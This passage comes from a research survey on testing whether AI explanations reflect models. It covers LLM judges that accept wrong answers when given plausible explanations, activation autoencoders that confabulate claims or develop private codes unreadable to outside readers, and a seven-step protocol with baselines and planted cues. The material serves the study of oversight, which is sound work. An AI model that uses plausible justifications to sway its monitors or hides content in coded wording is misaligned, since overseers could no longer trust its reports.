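*Would this change your answer?* applies the idea to behaviour found in real conversations. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses explaining a short program. When an investigating agent, itself a language model, renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A reader could predict this result from an explanation that the names misled the model, but not from one that cites weak arithmetic.

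The test turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved it by at most 15. The false claims are hypotheses the agent chose to test, so a reader can't dismiss them as silly. A capable reader can still guess many answers from the conversation alone, so the score is how much better a reader does when also given the explanation.

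The choice of reader can reverse a test's result. In one study, researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour and had other models read them. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A test with only a weak reader would have shown an improvement.

This approach works only where a clean edit of the prompt reveals the cause, and anyone who can run the model could try that edit themselves. The researchers present it as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also used the same pipeline to produce training data, running it on 4,000 prompts with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

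### Judges that accept a plausible explanation

Developers often have a language model grade an answer together with its explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanation changes the verdict on the answer. The researchers gave 14 image-reading models an image, a question and a candidate answer to judge, but no reference answer. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there.

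The main set has 180 questions, 96 with wrong answers and 84 with correct ones. Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the explanations to support the answers. The table shows how often the 14 judges rejected the answers on average.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
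| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Without explanations, the judges missed more than half of the wrong answers. Explanations raised that share by about 13 percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers the judges rejected by about 11 points. These changes nearly cancel, so overall accuracy barely shows them, falling only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

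Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept. Let z convert a rejection rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

ability = z(wrong rejected) − z(correct rejected),

threshold = ½ [z(wrong rejected) + z(correct rejected)].

Putting the averages from the table into these formulas gives an ability of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications, a small change. The threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges accept answers much more readily. Cai and colleagues made the calculation for each judge and reached the same conclusion, finding a statistically clear shift towards acceptance but no statistically clear average change in ability.

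Generic explanations with no details about the question didn't have this effect. They made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. So these judges can notice when an explanation has nothing to do with the case, but specific support for the answer sways them whether or not the image confirms it. Persuasive style added nothing, as raters' persuasiveness scores for 41 rhetorical techniques had no correlation with the drop in rejections.

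Some judges were more susceptible than others. The open-source models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, while two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers than before. Warning the judges, or having them solve the question first, gave limited protection that varied by model. The main set had only 96 wrong answers, so the figures for individual judges are rough, but the average pattern also appeared with explanations from a different generator and on a separate dataset.

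### Rebuilding activations from a description

Some written explanations describe a model's activations instead of justifying its answer. In a natural-language autoencoder, a verbaliser model turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor model turns the text back into an activation. The explanation scores higher the closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, so nobody has to label or read anything to score it.

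Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, shows why this score can overlook false claims. The description needs only enough information to rebuild the activation, and a false detail costs nothing if the reconstructor ignores it. To test a single claim c in a description d, Dingeto changes that claim alone and measures the drop in the score:

drop(c) = score(d) − score(d with c changed).

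If a description mentions a red mirror and its score stays the same when "red" is changed to "blue", the score is not evidence for the colour.

Dingeto ran this check on 1,517 specific claims from a published autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the result for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect copy, but the score depended on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since the check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed without the content words, so it seems to reflect the general gist of the descriptions.

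Dingeto found a worse problem in small artificial settings where the true content was known exactly. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, so the copy depended on false wording whose intended meaning no outside reader could know. When an independent reconstructor replaced the original one, the share of these coded claims that affected the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

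Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, changes the model being explained. During training, simple linear predictors read its activations and try to recover chosen facts, such as which content words have appeared. The training loss becomes

language-modelling loss + w × loss of the predictors,

where w sets how much the predictors count. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple tool can read. An auditor can then train a fresh probe, another linear predictor, and check the description's claims against it.

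On Pythia-160M, a small language model, when a new verbaliser named words as having appeared, it was right 44% of the time after RECAP, compared with 6% without it. The probe was more accurate than the verbaliser's prose. Given a true claim and a false one, it scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary model. It also remained accurate when an attacker swapped true words for false ones while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible.

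The protection covers only the facts the developers chose in advance, and it gave no advantage on other words. It requires training the model further, and Dingeto tested it only on models up to the size of Pythia-160M. A probe shows what an activation stores, which may differ from what the model uses. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three language models. They found that as reconstruction improved, the source text contradicted or didn't support a larger share of the claims in the explanations. That share was between 76% and 93% in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Some unsupported claims may be true of the activation, which can hold associations that the source text never states, but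 the invented names in one example are hard to defend that way.

The descriptions did become more informative. Lek and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge has to say who lent the book, once from the right description and once from the description of the other text. The score is

log [p(right answer | right description) / p(right answer | other description)].

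A description that mentions only lending a book scores 0, because it fits both texts. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the score is 1.39. Like the subclass test, this test requires a description to give more than the general category. In the retrained autoencoders, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 early in training, while unsupported claims also increased.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help a model remove noise from an activation rather than produce a single copy of it. It kept most of the gain in information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims. But it doesn't check claims against the source text either, so it can still reward false wording.

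### Do the descriptions add anything to the input text?

A reader can tell who lent the book from the sentence alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared two verbalisation methods with a baseline that received only the input text. The task was to supply a related fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact for two language models.

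| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which needs no training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline, so a good score on this task can't show that a verbaliser reveals anything about the model's processing. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LIT on most kinds of fact. When they tested verbalisers that had learned facts the target model hadn't, the verbalisers often answered with those facts, so a factually correct description can still be wrong about the target model.

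Predicting the effect of an edit is a harder task. In *Would this change your answer?*, tools that read activations did not improve predictions over the conversation alone, although activations might be expected to help. The paper tested natural-language autoencoders and two other kinds of tool on two target models. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, received the conversation and could use a tool up to five times. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers.

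The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits mattered. The causal link may be absent from the activations, or the tools may fail to extract it.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those audits, the tools could detect a concept, such as a secret word, that did not appear in the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause of the model's behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the reader needs to know which part mattered.

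## How should a new plausibility test be designed?

A new plausibility test should score something that the predicted label doesn't determine, and report how much better each method does than methods that ignore the model. The seven steps below apply to explanations that show training examples, and most also apply to highlights and written reasons. The steps combine controls that researchers have mostly used one at a time, so nobody yet knows how well the whole procedure works.

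### 1. State what the explanation should add

A designer can start by completing this sentence: "From the explanation, but not from the prediction alone, the user can tell ..." For a photograph that a model labels "animal", the missing words might be "which kind of animal the model connected it with". For highlights in a review, they might be "which words would change the prediction if deleted".

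Stating the goal in advance rules out the class test, since a matching label adds nothing to the prediction. It also makes it harder to change the goal after seeing the results. The training image that users find most convincing is often not the one whose removal would change the model most. Without a stated goal, researchers can take a method that fails to find one kind of image and present it as a way of finding the other.

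The sentence takes minutes to write, but it limits what researchers can claim afterwards. If a method passes the test, they can say it did what the sentence describes, which is a much weaker claim than saying it "gives better explanations".

### 2. List the empty methods that must not pass

An empty method is one that couldn't make the sentence true but might still score well. Researchers should choose these methods before running the test, so that they can't leave out one that turns out to score well. The table lists five, with their scores on the subclass test for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

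| Empty method | What it uses | Subclass score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.10 (expected) |
| Label-only | The predicted label | 0.20 (expected) |
| Nearest input | The pixels | 0.29 |
| Nearest input within the predicted label | The pixels and the predicted label | About 0.39 |
| Unrelated embedder | A different network | Not measured |

The 0.39 is a stand-in taken from Grad-Cos's score on a two-class logistic regression, where Grad-Cos amounts to choosing the nearest input with the predicted label. That model was less accurate than MobileNetV2, so the test used a different mix of photographs, and a direct run might give a somewhat different score.

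The last method, potentially the strongest, uses a second network trained on the ten original CIFAR-10 classes and shows a random training image from whichever class that network predicts. It makes no use of the model it is supposed to explain, but it should pass on roughly 89% of inputs, because the MobileNetV2 that Hanawa and colleagues trained on those ten classes was right 89% of the time. None of their fourteen metrics scored above 0.71 on the same dataset.

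Rejecting every metric that scores below 0.89 would be unfair, since the explained model may not separate the classes that well. But if an unrelated embedder gets the best score, a high score can't show that an explanation reflects the model. The test can still be used to reject bad methods, while evidence that an explanation is connected to the model has to come from the controls in step 5.

Other forms of explanation need their own baselines. Highlights should be compared with random words and with words typical of the predicted label. Written reasons should be compared with a restatement of the answer and with an argument by someone who has never seen the model.

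The first four methods in the table need no gradients or extra training, so they take almost no compute. The embedder has to process the training set once.

### 3. Score something the label doesn't determine

Researchers can use the hidden subclass or another property, such as the camera that took a photograph, the hospital that supplied an X-ray or the topic of a film review. The property should vary within each label, so that a method can't pass by matching the label alone. It should also be what the explanation is supposed to reveal, as stated in step 1.

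The researchers then need to confirm that the model represents the hidden category. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from the model's activations, and test it on new examples. They should repeat this with an untrained copy of the network and with the raw inputs. If the probe does no better with the trained network than with these two, a method that finds the category may be getting it from the pixels.

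This check stops a method from passing when, for example, it explains a "7" by showing another "7", even though the model only distinguishes odd from even. It requires one small classifier per layer and labels for the hidden category. For a new dataset, the labels may take the most work.

Testing whether the model also uses the category requires changing the input or the training data, as planted cues do.

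### 4. Compute the floor and rescale the score

Let s be a method's raw score and f the label-only floor, which is K/C for C equal subclasses in K merged classes. The rescaled score is

(s − f) / (1 − f).

The corrected score is 0 for a label-only method and 1 for a perfect one. Cohen's kappa uses the same correction to measure how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce.

Suppose a method identifies the right subclass on a share q of the inputs and picks a random example with the predicted label on the rest. Its expected score is s = q + (1 − q)f, and solving for q gives the formula above. A rescaled score of 0.64 is therefore the expected result for a method that identifies the right subclass for 64% of inputs and picks at random for the other 36%.

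The table shows this calculation for four metrics on MobileNetV2, where f = 0.2. The last column instead uses f = 0.39, which is approximately the score of the nearest input within the predicted label.

| Metric | Raw score | Rescaled score | Standard error | Rescaled against 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
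| Cosine, last layer | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Dot product, last layer | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.28 |

Rescaling makes datasets easier to compare. Grad-Cos has a raw score of 0.82 on the Vehicle network, while the all-layer cosine has 0.71 on CIFAR-10. But the floor for Vehicle is 0.5, so Grad-Cos's rescaled score is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64, the same as the all-layer cosine's rescaled score on CIFAR-10.

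The standard errors come from the spread of scores over ten runs. For Grad-Cos, the standard deviation was 0.03. Dividing by √10 gives the standard error of the mean, and dividing that by 0.8 converts it to the new scale. The last-layer dot product is about three standard errors above zero, but it may still find nothing beyond the label, because rounding in the published figures could reduce that to two and the floor assumes equal subclasses.

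Drawing 500 inputs at random should give the all-layer cosine a standard deviation of about √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500) = 0.02 between runs, but the published figure is 0.04. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from differences between the trained models, so using extra compute to train more models would help more than testing more photographs on each one.

Choosing the nearest input among those with the predicted label is a stricter baseline than choosing by label alone, because it also uses similarity between the raw inputs. A metric can beat the label-only baseline just by comparing pixels. Last-layer cosine similarity clearly beats the label-only baseline, but it seems to do worse than comparing pixels among images with the predicted label.

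When the baseline isn't random, the rescaled score no longer estimates a share of inputs, because the metric and the baseline may pass on the same ones. A better test runs both on the same inputs and counts those on which only one passes. If the metric alone passes on 150 of 500 inputs and the baseline alone on 75, the metric leads by 75/500, or 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points.

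The strict baseline adds very little computation, but it can be unfair to an accurate method. If a model compares images by their pixels, a faithful explanation will tie with the baseline. A tie means the test found no evidence that the method used the model, not that the method ignored it.

### 5. Add controls that change one thing at a time

Shuffling the hidden labels is the easiest control to run. Researchers keep the model, the inputs and each method's chosen examples the same, but randomly swap the subclass names among the training images within each merged class. A cat in group "A" might now be labeled a truck but would stay in group "A". Researchers then score the same explanations again.

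After shuffling, a method can match the subclass only if it matches the merged label and then gets the subclass right by chance. With subclasses of equal size, its expected score is the floor times the share of its examples that have the right merged label. If a method scores nearly as well with shuffled names as with real ones, its original score came from matching labels. The control also catches scoring errors and adjusts for unequal subclasses. It takes seconds to run, but researchers should average over many shuffles, because a single shuffle gives erratic results for a method that often shows the same image.

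The precedent comes from research on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked what it means when a probe predicts a word's part of speech from a model's activations. The activations might represent parts of speech, or the probe might have learned the task by recognising individual words.

Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag from the same 45 tags as the real task. If "cat" gets tag 17, it keeps that tag in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

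| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large network is also very good at memorising random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Dropout, a common way to keep networks from memorising, didn't reliably help.

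The control also affected comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also point out that a lookup table would be the best possible probe for the control task. They argue that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its selectivity.

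They propose control functions instead, which remove something from the activations and measure how much information is lost. In their experiments, the control kept each word's identity but removed its context. The language model BERT gave more information about parts of speech than ordinary word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and at most 9% more. This control is closer to the nearest-input baseline than to shuffled labels, because it compares the model with a simpler source of the same information.

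Another problem is that control-task accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially for all three probing methods when the model was randomly initialised. Despite these objections, the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

The criticism is a good reason to publish both scores, not just the difference. A method that drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when the labels are shuffled has the same difference as one that drops from 0.6 to 0.2, but the two drops may have quite different causes. The probe from step 3 also needs this kind of control.

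The next control changes the model while keeping the input and the explained label fixed. The replacement is usually an untrained model, but a model with similar accuracy that relies on different features is more informative. If the explanations stay the same, they don't reflect the difference between the models. This control detects the unrelated embedder, but it requires training a second model.

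### Planting a cue with a known answer

A planted cue provides such a pair of models. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial words into texts and made them determine the label. They then checked whether highlighting methods ranked those words first. The cues came in three kinds:

- **Single word:** One artificial word means "positive" and another means "negative".
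- **Word in context:** These words determine the label only if a third artificial word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** Both words are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

The researchers used two checks to confirm that the model relied on the cue. A model trained with the cue should be almost perfect on new texts that contain it, and it was at least 99.7% accurate in every case. A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on those texts, and it was 50% accurate. Some popular versions of highlighting methods still did poorly on simple cues, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

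The ordered pair makes the best plausibility test of the three. A method that highlights words typical of the predicted label would find the single-word cue using only the model's prediction. It could not find the ordered pair this way, because each word is equally common under both labels.

A method that highlights any strange-looking word could still pass. Researchers could detect this by training another model on the same texts, including the artificial words, but with labels that don't depend on the order of those words. If the method highlights the pair just as strongly for this model, it is responding to the text rather than the model. This check requires one more training run for each cue.

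When Yolcu and colleagues introduced DualView in 2024, they used an earlier version of their shortcut-detection test on methods that explain predictions with training examples. For each test image that the model misclassified because of the planted mark, a method passed if the training example it ranked highest also had the mark.

The published expected score for a random method is 0.030, because 3% of all the training images carried the mark. But the marked images all came from one of the ten classes and made up about 30% of it. A label-only method would therefore score about 0.30, ten times the published baseline. Using two different marks within the class, each on 15% of its images, and requiring methods to identify the right one would lower the label-only score to 0.15. Marking fewer images would also lower it, but the model might then fail to learn the mark.

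A planted cue is the correct explanation only if the model uses it. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a network trained on synthetic data may rely on features other than those the designers linked to the label. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a small network whose decision boundary doesn't match the importance scores implied by its data. Natural data is even harder to use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that a bird classifier may rely partly on the background, so an outline of the bird isn't necessarily the correct explanation.

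Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show how to check this in images. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then measured each model's accuracy on images that contained only the clothing or only the cue. The difference shows which one the model relies on more.

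They also tested training methods that penalised highlights outside the clothing. On average, these methods increased the share of highlighting on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images instead improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A model can therefore learn to produce more plausible highlights while changing its decisions very little, and a test that only compares highlights with human expectations would not detect this.

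Planted cues are artificial, which is their main drawback. A method that finds a coloured square may still miss the subtler patterns that a model learns from ordinary data.

### 6. Draw fresh class groupings

Researchers should randomly regroup the original classes into merged classes for each evaluation. Otherwise, developers can tune a method to the published grouping, for instance by choosing the layers that happen to separate the original classes within each merged class.

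This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good settings and measures each one in a single run with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.09 too high on average. Testing on a fresh grouping with newly trained models would remove most of that advantage.

The published procedure for the subclass test doesn't list a new grouping among the steps it repeats for each run. Drawing a new grouping each time would need no extra models. The organisers of a public benchmark could publish the code that draws the groups and keep the random seed secret until developers have submitted their methods.

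Fresh groupings will make scores vary more between runs and comparisons with older results less exact. Methods also have to be run again for each new set of models. A developer can still use the original classes, which are public for CIFAR-10, and a network trained on all ten would do well under any grouping. Preventing this requires new hidden categories from time to time, and someone has to label them.

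### 7. Check a sample with another kind of evidence

A method can pass every automatic step and still produce explanations that people misread or ignore. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for asking people. In the HotpotQA study by Schuff and colleagues, most of the correlations between such scores and the crowdworkers' ratings were below 0.5. No automatic explanation score corresponded to one particular rating, such as how useful people found the explanation.

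In a small study, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) show what users can miss. They planted misleading words in film reviews, such as particular adjectives or first names that appeared only in positive training reviews. Nine graduate students then looked at explanations of the model's mistakes and tried to name the planted words and the associated label.

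| Explanation | Named the planted words | Named the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples chosen by relative influence | 3.7% | 100% |
| Highlights in the review | 31.6% | 100% |
| Highlights in the chosen training examples | 47.0% | 94.5% |

With training examples alone, the students got the label right 100% of the time but found the cause only 3.7% of the time. A study that measured only label accuracy would have given these explanations a perfect score. Nine students took part, and each saw ten reviews per method, so the exact percentages are very uncertain, but a gap this large is still hard to dismiss.

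User studies also need a baseline score. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants predicted whether a classifier would say that a photograph was about baseball. One group saw only the photograph, while the other also saw its four nearest neighbours in two of the three rounds. The classifier was right on 14 of every 20 photographs, so a participant who assumed it was always right would score 70%. The researchers also chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to a different class, which makes it harder to succeed by reading off a shared label.

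The study should also include the empty methods from step 2. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) included something close to a label-only method by showing some participants ten images that the model had assigned to a class. In a new test, one group could see only the prediction, a second could also see a random example with the predicted label, a third the nearest input with that label, and a fourth the method's own example. Comparing the last two groups would show what consulting the model adds for users.

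A model that is right 96% of the time gives participants few mistakes to notice, so *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) used misclassifications for 43% of its test items. This makes the study more informative, but may make participants more suspicious than ordinary users. The task should resemble the intended use. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which people trusted rule-based explanations more than examples when making decisions, but trusted examples more when doing a substitute task.

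Testing explanations with people can be inexpensive. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), 163 participants judged 32 classifications each and were paid about £320 in total. But comparing several methods requires many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, a study needs about 290 independent answers per group, and more if each person answers several questions. It therefore makes sense to test only the few methods that pass the automatic steps with people. If the model is small, researchers can also retrain it without some of the chosen examples, which tests the examples' effect on the model but not on the user.
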